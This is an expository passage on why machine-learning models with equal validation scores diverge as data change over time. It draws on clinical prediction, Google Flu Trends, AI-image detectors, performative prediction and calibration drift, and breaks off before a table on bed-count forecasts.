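A 10% disagreement between two models with 90% accuracy is ordinary. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that when neural networks of the same design are trained on the same data with different seeds, the share of familiar test cases on which two of them agree is roughly equal to their accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the decision boundary, where a model switches from one answer to the other, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. If borderline cases or members of those groups become more common, d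 will tend to grow.

The formula also implies that the gap between two models can never exceed d. Hsu and colleagues derive the same limit for models under deliberate attack, and the argument applies to any dataset. Under pure concept drift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so two frozen models keep disagreeing at the same rate as at validation. If that rate was 10%, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points, however much the outcomes change, unless the distribution of inputs changes too.

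Low disagreement at validation does not protect against such a change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five policies, or rules for choosing actions, that behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete. They began to differ when they had more jobs. One always finished six jobs but never seven.

Models can disagree more on new data without differing more in accuracy. When D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier with different seeds, pairs of copies disagreed on about 16% of standard test photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on about 51%. The spread in accuracy between copies stayed near 0.2 points on both. The copies made different mistakes in nearly equal numbers, so swapping one for another would have changed many answers but hardly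 changed the score.

### Shortcuts that tie with sounder rules

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data through a link that may not last. Because of shortcuts, two models with the same validation score can differ greatly in how well they perform in later years.

For example, a blood marker and the referring clinic might each correctly indicate whether a patient has a disease 90% of the time, with independent errors. A model that uses only one of these clues is 90% accurate, whichever it uses. Combining them doesn't help, because when two equally reliable clues conflict, there is no basis for choosing between them. A model that uses both and picks one at random when they conflict is right in the 81% of cases where both are right and in half of the 18% where they conflict, for a total of 90%.

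If the clinics merge and the referral clue becomes worthless, the blood-marker model still scores 90%, but the mixed model scores 70% and the clinic model 50%. The formula gives the same 40-point gap between the blood-marker and clinic models. They now disagree on half of all cases, and the blood-marker model is right on 90% of those and the clinic model on the other 10%, so the gap is 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40. No validation set from before the merger could have separated the three models, however large it was.

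Real models vary in this way. D'Amour and Heller report that the seed affected how heavily language models built by the same pipeline relied on stereotyped links between gender and occupation. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same. Runs of a given network started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. For one network, three of five runs did well on all three unfamiliar sets of shapes and two did much worse. For another, four did well and one did much worse. These two set-ups generalised best, and others showed a less consistent split, but the pattern suggests that some runs learned the general rule and the rest learned something narrower.

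Under some conditions, the model with the higher validation score can even be the less durable one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST so that colour partly gave away the answer, and mislabelled some of the training images. Among models that fitted these noisy labels completely, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy once the link between colour and label weakened, so choosing the top scorer would have been worse than choosing at random. When the labels were clean, or when training stopped early, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate after the link weakened. The reversal seen with noisy labels also appeared in a dataset of satellite images.

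### A hospital that changes its routine

The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues that comes closest to ordinary model ageing concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospital records contain physiological clues to the injury, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational clues, which come from the way the hospital works. For example, a test ordered in the middle of the night may mean that a doctor is already worried. Operational clues help prediction, but the hospital can alter them by changing its timetable.

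The researchers trained 15 recurrent neural networks, which process a patient's record step by step and keep a running summary. The networks differed only in their random seed or the type of recurrent unit they used. On ordinary test data, they scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale of 0 to 100 for the area under the precision–recall curve, normalised for how common the condition is. This measure summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct and what share of true cases it catches.

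The researchers then shifted the times of the entries in the test records and, in a further version, also cut back the laboratory tests. The patients' condition stayed the same, so the score of a model that relied on physiology should have changed little. Instead, the scores of the 15 networks spread further apart, as one would expect if they relied on the operational clues to different degrees.

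The gap between networks widened only modestly, though. In the breakdown by time of day, the largest gap was about 1.2 points on unaltered records, 1.5 points with the times shifted and 1.7 points with the laboratory tests cut as well. All three are smaller than the 2.0-point range reported for the ordinary test data as a whole. The experiment also simulated an operational change rather than using records from later years, in which timetables, tests, patients and treatments might all have changed together. The results support the claim that tied models can depend on different parts of a hospital's routine, but we can't tell from them how far the models would diverge in five years of real use.

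D'Amour and Heller describe a test involving a more realistic change. The models detected diabetic eye disease from photographs and differed only in their seed. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than one would expect from the ordinary validation results. Clinics do replace cameras, so a frozen model could well face this change while in use.

### How far apart can tied models move?

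D'Amour and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models, simplified neural networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the layer after it. If two large models of this kind are trained on the same data but with independently drawn first layers, their errors on new data from the training distribution are almost identical. But for either model, some small shift of the inputs greatly increases its error and hardly affects the other's, because the harmful shift depends on that model's random weights.

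The theorem shows that two models can tie, even when measured on unlimited data, and still perform very differently after a small change in the data. This is a worst-case result, because the change is chosen to hurt one particular model. Real changes, such as a new camera or a new billing code, aren't chosen that way and might affect both models equally or neither.

Hsu and colleagues prove that models close to the best stay close to it if covariate shift is small enough. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is no more than ε²/8 between the old and new inputs, any model whose loss was within ε/2 of the best before the shift will be within ε of the best afterwards. All the models may still get worse.

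That condition is very strict. If models within two points of the best must stay within four, ε is 0.04 and the permitted divergence is 0.04²/8 = 0.0002. A hospital whose patients are half men and half women would reach that limit if the split changed to 51% and 49%. Most changes over several years will be larger, so the theorem won't apply to them. Together, the two theorems leave open whether tied models diverge under a wide range of realistic shifts, which can be determined only from data.

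Research on *predictive multiplicity*, in which near-best models make conflicting predictions, has only recently begun to consider time. The concept overlaps heavily with underspecification, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the Rashomon effect, which concerns models that perform equally well regardless of how they behave on data from elsewhere, from underspecification, which concerns behaviour outside the training distribution. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) found that earlier studies of multiplicity had dealt only with static prediction, and extended the idea to forecasts at different distances into the future.

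*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study so far, compared 19 neural forecasting designs on 11 public datasets. It examined whole forecast paths, such as the predicted values for each of the next several days. Models with nearly equal overall error often predicted quite different paths, and a single pair could predict movements in opposite directions at 57% of steps.

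Two models with nearly the same validation score can still make very different forecasts, because the score measures the total error but not where the errors fall. If a model makes 1,000 forecasts with a mean squared error of 1, its squared errors sum to 1,000. In principle, one model could be exactly right in every case but one, where its forecast is 31.6 too high, while another is 31.6 too low in that same case and exactly right in the rest. Their scores would be equal, but their forecasts for that case would differ by about 63. No sensible model behaves like this, but the score alone does not rule it out.

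Both studies concern how far ahead a model predicts, not how long ago it was trained. A direct test would be to freeze a set of near-best models and track their disagreements and scores over several years of new data.

### How much of the gap is down to chance in training?

Seeds may, however, matter much less on real later data than on blurred photographs or altered hospital records. *WILDS* (2020) supports this objection. It is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including satellite images from later years. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on familiar data, excluding two datasets where shifted performance was measured on smaller groups. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen runs would typically differ by about 2.9 points after the shift and 2.3 before it, so chance in training would add little to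 the divergence.

WILDS suggests why the spread it reports was so small. Each dataset offered training data from several sources, plus a validation set of shifted cases to help choose the model. Ordinary pipelines lack this information, and a developer releasing a model today has no validation set from three years ahead. In the TabReD benchmark, which is closer to normal practice, near-identical copies generally varied more on later data.

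Some apparent differences between seeds are also noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained the same image classifier many times and found that, after full training, the spread in test accuracy matched what independent errors on each image would produce. The copy with the highest validation score is therefore unlikely to be better than the others on new images from the same source. The disagreement formula can help check whether later gaps are the same kind of noise. If two models are equally good and disagree on a share d of n independent cases, the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With 10% disagreement and 1,000 cases, that is one percentage point, so a one-point gap would mean little. With 40% disagreement and the same number of cases, a 24-point gap would be twelve standard deviations from zero.

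*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) presents a broader challenge. Across many model designs, settings and amounts of training, accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data, including on satellite images. If the relation were exact, models with the same validation score would also match each other later.

Even when validation accuracy and accuracy on shifted data are strongly correlated across a wide range of models, models with the same validation score can differ on the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) treats an R² of at least 0.95 as strong. Suppose a collection runs from poor models to excellent ones, and their accuracies on shifted data have a standard deviation of 10 points. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, so among models with the same validation score the standard deviation would be 10 × √0.05, or about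 2.2 points. With an R² of 0.75, it would be 5 points. A validation score can thus separate good models from bad ones but is little help in predicting which of two finalists will stay accurate. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some shifts, including one in the classification of tissue samples from different hospitals.

Changing the seed is the smallest change developers make to a pipeline. Rival products usually also differ in design, inputs and data preparation, and the ridge regression and neural network in the ageing experiment on Basel's weather differed in design. Attributing a later gap to a model's design requires knowing how much copies of the same design vary, which can't be measured from one trained copy of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues for taking this variation into account in medical imaging.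 In its simulations, realistic variation between seeds increased the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

### Does averaging several models remove the problem?

If chance picks one model from many, an obvious response is to train several and average their predictions. An expression that Hsu and colleagues use in studying privacy shows how much this can achieve. For a given case, let p be the true probability of the outcome, μ the mean prediction of N near-best models, and σ² the variance of their predictions. If a team averages m of these models, picked at random, the expected squared error of the averaged probability is

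(p − μ)² + σ²·(N − m) / ((N − 1)·m)

Averaging several models' predictions shrinks the second term, which comes from the choice of model, but not the first, which is the error of the group's mean prediction. Suppose the predictions of a very large group of models have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their mean is off by 0.05. A single model's typical error is √(0.0025 + 0.01), or about 0.11. Averaging ten models reduces it to about 0.06, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.05. If two teams each averaged many runs of the same pipeline, their predictors would be nearly identical and would hardly diverge. Both could still lose accuracy in later years if all the runs relied on the same shortcut, because averaging would preserve it.

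When only some models rely on the shortcut, the result depends on how many. Averaging the blood-marker model with the clinic model from the earlier example gives 70% accuracy after the merger, between the clinic model's 50% and the blood-marker model's 90%. In a vote among five models, three that used the blood marker would outvote two that used the clinic, and the group would be 90% accurate. If three used the clinic and two used the blood marker, accuracy would be 50%. The outcome depends on which rule the pipeline finds more often, which the validation score doesn't measure. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) builds its groups from accurate models that rely on different features, which makes it less likely that every member shares the same weakness.

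When the number of jobs rose, a majority vote among the five job-completing policies did better than a policy picked at random, which was the only alternative for someone who could not tell them apart. Allowing any action that at least one policy would have chosen made it possible to finish all the jobs at every level tested. At least one policy always chose a workable action, even where the majority chose a different one, but this looser rule still needs a way to pick the right action from those it allows.

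## Which changes in the world drive the models apart?

The type of change determines which of several models with equal validation scores loses accuracy. Models that rely on the codes in a hospital's software lose accuracy when the hospital replaces that software, and detectors that rely on the flaws of old image generators lose accuracy when a better generator appears.

### Changes in how data are recorded

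In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that recorded measurements in its intensive care units. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model with an input for code 211 now had no data for that input for any patient, and it had no parameter for the new code.

This is an extreme form of covariate shift, because the inputs now come in combinations that never occurred in the training data. It can also be concept drift. Before the switch, a missing measurement often meant that doctors had seen no need for the test, which was evidence of how ill the patient was. Afterwards, it could just mean that the number had moved to another column.

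Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the harm to models using MIMIC-III, a public dataset from this hospital. The dataset disguises the dates, but the researchers got permission to see the true years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. One set of models used 181 raw codes as inputs, and another used 68 clinical concepts, which the researchers made by merging codes for the same thing. White blood cell count, for example, combined three codes from the old system with one from the new.

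The table gives each model's AUROC on a random split and its largest drop in AUROC from 2003 to any later year. The LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent neural networks, and the GRU-D has a built-in way to handle missing values.

| Model | Raw codes, random split | Raw codes, largest drop | Concepts, random split | Concepts, largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
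| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, the random forest and the GRU-D almost tied on the random split, but the forest's largest drop was 0.11 greater. The random split didn't reveal this difference because it put records from both systems into the training set. The two models averaged 0.76 and 0.75 over all the later years, so the choice between them mattered mainly in the bad years. Grouping the codes made every drop smaller, but the models still diverged. Logistic regression and the LSTM started 0.01 apart on grouped inputs, but one lost at most 0.01 while the other lost 0.13.

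The researchers retrained these models every year on all earlier records, which didn't help at the changeover because those records used the old codes. *Rethinking clinical prediction*, an earlier paper by Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018), provides evidence on models frozen after training. Random forests that used raw codes lost about 0.3 in AUROC over ten years, but a forest trained on grouped inputs from fewer than 2,000 patients in 2001 and 2002 still had an AUROC of 0.744 in 2012.

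Grouped inputs lasted longer because "heart rate" still meant heart rate after the switch. But the researchers drew up their groups afterward, when they knew both sets of codes, and a model built in 2005 could not have included code 220045. A hospital that wants this protection has to update the translation table on the day the software changes, even if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Grouping codes automatically by their written descriptions was a poor substitute. It helped logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. Coding changes in SEER, the US cancer registry, pose a similar problem.

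### Changes in outcome frequency and population

AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. When the outcome becomes rarer, however, predicted probabilities become too high, as in the earlier cough example, and models with equal accuracy can separate. Let π be the share of cases with the outcome, sensitivity the share of those that a model catches, and specificity the share of the other cases that it correctly clears:

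accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

Suppose model A has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 62%, and model B has 84% and 92%. When three-quarters of cases have the outcome, both are 86% accurate. When that share halves to 37.5%, A's accuracy falls to 74% and B's rises to 89%. A becomes less accurate because most of its errors are false alarms, which occur only in cases without the outcome, and those cases are now more common.

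*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Luchian, Salim and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the predicted outcome became about half as common. Its models predicted whether infections with *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, would resist every antibiotic tested at a hospital in Iași, Romania. AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on cases from 2020 to 2023 (repeatedly training on most of the cases and testing on the rest), but 0.586 on cases from 2024. Over the same period, the share of infections that resisted every antibiotic tested fell from 75.7% to 37.6%.

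The fall in frequency can't by itself explain the fall in AUROC. Either the resistant and non-resistant cases also came to look different, or the original AUROC of 0.924 overstated how good the model was. There are signs that it was overstated. The researchers had only 134 resistant cases for 65 inputs, and their own correction for overfitting lowered the original AUROC to 0.874. The inputs also included results for 25 antibiotics, from which, according to the paper, the outcome can be worked out directly. A rule based only on those results should have kept working in 2024, so the model had probably learned something less stable.

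The 2024 sample is also very small. The paper gives its size as 60 cases in some places and 93 in others, but only 93 fits a share of 37.6%, which would be 35 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the later AUROC runs from 0.468 to 0.695, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole drop, but its true size is uncertain. In cross-validation, a neural network and boosted trees did not differ significantly, scoring 0.926 and 0.947. In 2024 the neural network scored higher, at 0.671 against 0.620, but with so few cases that may well be noise.

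A changed population can also affect similar models unequally. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) built six models of the same design, each predicting a different decision by child psychiatrists at a Turkish university hospital. They trained the models on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 209 from 2022 to 2025. By then, different departments were referring the patients, and several of the decisions had become more or less common. AUROC was 0.532 for psychosocial management, close to chance, and 0.587 for additional assessment, while the other four models did better. The researchers warn against attributing this simply to the passage of time, because the service had been interrupted and reorganised between the two periods.

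### Changes in behaviour behind a proxy

Some models predict one thing from another that usually accompanies it. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the share of doctor's visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to publish the official figures, so Google used web searches as a stand-in. Its engineers compared 50 million common queries with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that tracked those figures best. A regression estimated the share of visits from the volume of those queries.

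The method works as long as people with the same illness search in the same way. If their habits change, the same volume of searches implies a different amount of flu, which is concept drift. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, show how this can make models diverge after years of agreement. They built three simple models, each from a single query: "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia". All three closely followed the CDC figures until the 2009 swine flu pandemic. During the pandemic, the flu model still did, but the other two clearly underestimated flu.

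The full model had the same weakness, since queries about complications such as pneumonia made up 48% of its search volume. In the pandemic's first wave, its correlation with the CDC figures was 0.290, compared with 0.906 before the pandemic. That September, Google released an updated model with more queries about flu symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.945, but its training data included that wave, so the comparison favors the update.

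The updated model later erred in the other direction, overestimating flu. In the 2012–13 season, it estimated 2.68 times as much flu-like illness above the normal baseline as the official data showed. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that its national R² fell from 0.94 in the period used to fit it to 0.73 in live use. The original model's R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

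In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google report that in one week of January 2013 the company's flu model put flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits, when the CDC figure was 4.52%. They argue that heavy media coverage had led worried people to search for flu whether or not they were ill. The system already removed short spikes in searches, but it did not correct for a surge that lasted all season.

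In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues say they think news coverage of flu is unlikely to be the main cause of the model's overestimates. They doubt that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the 2005–06 bird flu scare or the 2009 pandemic. The model's estimate was also about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before its best-known failure, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The researchers attribute the errors at least partly to changes Google made to its search engine and to its decision not to use recent CDC figures as an input.

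Other evidence shows that news can affect flu searches. *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance* reports that local media coverage correlated with Google Flu Trends in three outbreaks, at 0.62 to 0.77, but not with calls to a nurses' telephone line. In spring 2009, coverage and the Google estimates peaked together with no matching rise in flu. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* describes similar spikes in flu searches when COVID-19 was in the news. News could therefore have contributed to the 2013 peak, but it does not easily explain the long run of earlier overestimates.

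Copeland and colleagues' figures also roughly separate the error due to the model's age from the error due to its design. In the January week, the model in use was 6.04 percentage points too high. The same kind of model, retrained on data up to 2012, was 3.69 points too high, so newer data would have removed about 2.4 points, or two-fifths of the error. A different type of regression was only 1.3 points too high, although Google's engineers chose it after they saw the failure.

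Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the service's mean squared error in 2012–13 was more than ten times that of any of the other five seasons they examined. Combining the Google estimates with recent CDC figures in a second model cut that season's error by 80%. A model can't detect a change in search habits from searches alone, but it can correct for one, whatever the cause, if it regularly receives data on true outcomes.

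### Opponents and new producers

People who want to avoid detection may study a detector and change what they produce. Malware authors do this, and the TESSERACT evaluation measured the effect on malware classifiers. Makers of image generators may have no interest in detectors, but as their images get more realistic, the flaws that detectors rely on disappear. In both cases, the items that detectors are meant to catch change while the legitimate ones stay much the same. This is concept drift, because a lack of visible flaws, for example, is no longer good evidence that an image is a real photograph.

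*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on images from early 2023 to late 2025. On one measure, a specialised detector called RINE fell from 74.69% to 39.34%, and another, BFree, fell from 70.66% to 41.73%, mainly because they missed more of the AI-generated images. On a second measure, RINE fell from 74.16% to 54.04%, while Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model that can interpret images, fell from 75.44% to 65.38%. The gap between the two grew from about 1 point to 11.

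Part of that gap may reflect when the two models were trained. Gemma 3 was trained on a large and more recent collection of web data, which may have included some of the test images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by training all its detectors on the same images. Across 33 generators, the detectors B-Free and DINO-MAC had average AUROCs of 0.916 and 0.915. On the 14 newest generators, B-Free scored 0.888 and DINO-MAC 0.856. If each generator counts equally in the averages, DINO-MAC must have led on the other 19, by about 0.959 to 0.937. Someone choosing between them based on the older generators would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the newer ones. A third detector, SPAI, was more stable, scoring about 0.82 on old and new generators alike, but it still scored lower than the other two on the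 newest ones.

Results for video look worse. *DF26* (2026) reports that leading detectors reached AUROCs of up to 0.943 on an established benchmark, but none exceeded 0.697 on its own collection of recent AI-generated videos, and most were near chance. The two collections may differ in more than the age of the generators, so the whole gap can't be attributed to time. *AI-GenBench*, a benchmark described in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), isolates the effect of time better. It orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date, so researchers can train a detector on the older ones and test it on the next.

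*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) scores a detector by how far its AUROC on the next generator exceeds 0.5, and treats losses over several generations as compounding. For example, a hypothetical detector that starts at 0.90 and keeps 80% of its margin over chance with each new generation would score 0.82 on the next one, then 0.76, then 0.70. Detectors of machine-written text face the same turnover of generators.

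A deliberate opponent threatens any one model more than ordinary progress does. A forger who can test images on a particular detector can search for the kind of small, targeted change described in the theorem by D'Amour and colleagues, which makes one of two models with equal validation scores fail while the other still works. Forgers have the most reason to target the most widely used detector, so it may fail sooner than a little-used one that did no worse in validation.

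### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's predictions can also change the data it is later tested on. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on this effect. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

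Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. *Performative prediction* is the setting in which D(θ) depends on θ. The model's expected loss in use, its performative risk, is then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Suppose a hospital model gives a group of patients a 40% risk of deterioration, which is correct when nobody acts on it. Staff then provide extra care in proportion to the predicted risk. A prediction of ŷ lowers the actual rate to

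R(ŷ) = 0.40 − 0.5ŷ

Once the model is in use, the rate is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, half the predicted risk. The model now appears to overstate the risk, even though neither the model nor the kinds of patient the hospital admits have changed.

If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 20%. Staff will then provide less extra care, and the rate will rise to 30%. The next version will predict 30%, and the rate will be 25%. Later versions converge on 26.7%, where prediction and outcome agree. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. For suitable loss functions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, but it may not if the response is abrupt. For example, if staff gave extra care only when the predicted risk was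 above 30%, and that care halved the rate, successive versions would alternate between 40% and 20% indefinitely.

The stable model in this example is accurate but worse for the patients, because 26.7% deteriorate, compared with 20% under the original model. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

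Acting on predictions can also make two equally good models appear to perform differently. Suppose A and B each flag 100 patients, with no overlap, and 40 in each group would deteriorate without extra care. The hospital uses only A and gives extra care to the patients it flags, which halves their rate of deterioration. In that year's records, 20 of A's patients deteriorate and 40 of B's do, so B looks twice as precise. If the hospital had used B instead, A would have looked better. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that models like these can be understood as predicting the risk without the system in place. A fair comparison therefore requires an estimate of how many patients would have deteriorated without the extra care.

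Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that shows what validation leaves out. Let φ be the model in use when the developers collected their data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A validation score estimates the first term. The bracketed term is the new model's effect on the data, which held-out records from before the model's release can't show. For the hospital model, this term is positive, so the error grows after release. For the video site, it can be negative because promotion makes some predictions come true. The score may then rise without the model capturing viewers' tastes any better.

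A prediction can change an outcome only if someone sees or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in maintaining that predictions about people are always performative. Two hospitals could run the same frozen model on similar patients and record different declines in performance because staff at one follow its advice more closely.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

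The speed of a change affects when a gap between models appears and whether it lasts. The switch to a new record system in Boston was sudden and affected models of every age at once. Good scores in the months before the switch were no evidence that a model would perform well after it. Recovery was slow even with yearly retraining, because old records still made up most of the training data. Among models using raw codes, only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records.

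Gradual change makes models diverge slowly. RINE and Gemma 3 moved apart by about 10 points between early 2023 and late 2025, an average of 2 points per half-year. In a test six months after release, a 2-point difference could easily be mistaken for noise. Gradual change may also begin before release. In the Romanian hospital, the share of fully resistant infections was above 80% from 2020 to 2022 but fell to 48% in 2023, the last year of training data. Cross-validation pooled the four years, so it gave no separate score for 2023, the year most like 2024.

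Recurring change can restore a model's performance without retraining. The original Google Flu Trends model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.290 with official figures in the spring and summer wave of 2009, but 0.916 in the autumn and winter wave. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms for flu in summer. The recovery was partial, because the model followed the epidemic's rise and fall but still underestimated its level.

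When changes recur, the date of a test can determine which model performs better. Suppose model A gets 10% of cases wrong in winter and 20% in summer, and model B does the reverse. Validation on a full year of data gives both an error rate of 15%, but B leads by 10 percentage points in a July test and trails by 10 in a January test.

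## Why can one measure of quality hold steady while another fails?

Whether a model has declined, or two models have diverged, also depends on the measure. A frozen model can keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become too high, and this pattern is common in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration (how well the probabilities match actual outcome rates) is typically more vulnerable than discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) to differences between places and periods.

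### Correcting for a change in frequency

The simplest cause is label shift, a change only in how common the outcome is. Bayes' theorem, which *Shift Happens* (2021) applies to this problem, gives the correct new probability for each case. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 0.25. If π is the prevalence, or the share of all cases with the outcome, the odds for a patient with inputs x are

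P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

The ratio P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0) is how much more typical these inputs are of patients with the outcome than of patients without it. Label shift leaves that ratio alone and changes only π. Dividing the new equation by the old one therefore gives

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose the prevalence of a disease falls from 20% to 10%. The prevalence odds fall from 0.25 to 0.111, so the correction factor is 0.444. If a frozen model gives a patient a 50% risk, the old odds are 1 and the correct odds are now 0.444, which is a probability of 0.444/1.444, or about 31%. The same calculation corrects a predicted 80% to 64% and a predicted 20% to 10%.

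Multiplying everyone's odds by the same positive number can't change their order, so the correction has no effect on AUROC. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) derives a test from this: if AUROC differs between the two populations, the change can't have been pure label shift. A steady AUROC doesn't prove that the change was pure label shift, because other kinds of drift can also leave the ranking intact.

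The correction in this example subtracts 0.81 from every patient's log-odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in a model's log-odds therefore stays the same size when the prevalence changes, although the error in probability may grow or shrink. The correction requires no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker developed it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* for classifiers trained on data with unrepresentative outcome frequencies, as in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many patients with and without a disease to include.

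### Seven models of kidney injury

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. The models included several kinds of regression, a random forest and a neural network. They were built on data from patients admitted in 2003 to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States, then tested on each of the next nine years. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 for every model, but they all came to overestimate the risk.

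Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If label shift had been the only change, the correction factor would have been 0.79, and a predicted risk of 20% should have become about 16.5%.

Under pure label shift, the correction factor doesn't depend on the model, so seven models that all began well calibrated would have needed the same correction. Instead, overestimation grew over the years for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link the general overestimation to the falling injury rate. The differences between methods coincided with concept drift, a change in how the inputs related to the outcome. Checking calibration would have revealed both the decline and the divergence between models, which AUROC alone would have missed.

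A related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. There, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression models do not always drift more than machine-learning models.

### Safer surgery for patients who look sicker

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, became worse at estimating how many patients would die but stayed about as good at ranking them by risk. In British and Irish records of 317,292 operations, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, 1.4 times the observed 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, 2.7 times the observed 2.8%. Van Calster and colleagues report that its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without any systematic decline.

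Label shift alone can't explain these figures. If only label shift had occurred, fewer patients would have had the characteristics typical of those who die, and the average prediction would have fallen too. Instead, it rose by two percentage points because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, so a patient with given characteristics became less likely to die, which is concept drift. The ranking of patients by risk probably held steady because better care reduced the risk of death by a similar proportion in high-risk and low-risk patients.

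*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of 15 years of British national records, found the same pattern among patients in their eighties, whose hospital death rate halved, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE remained high.

An outdated model that predicts too many deaths also makes hospitals look better than they are. In 2011, a surgical unit with a typical mix of patients and a 5% death rate would have had nearly twice the national rate, but a third fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted. A revised version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012. According to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, it improved calibration and kept a similar AUROC, and researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions again.

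### Good rankings and wrong bed counts

Some uses of a model hardly depend on ranking. A manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare can add up the admission probabilities of everyone in the emergency department. Ten patients with a 30% risk each add up to three expected beds, whichever patients need them. Williams and colleagues calculated this total for each day in their Australian simulation and compared it with actual admissions. The table gives the results for the frozen model and two versions that they retrained on a schedule.

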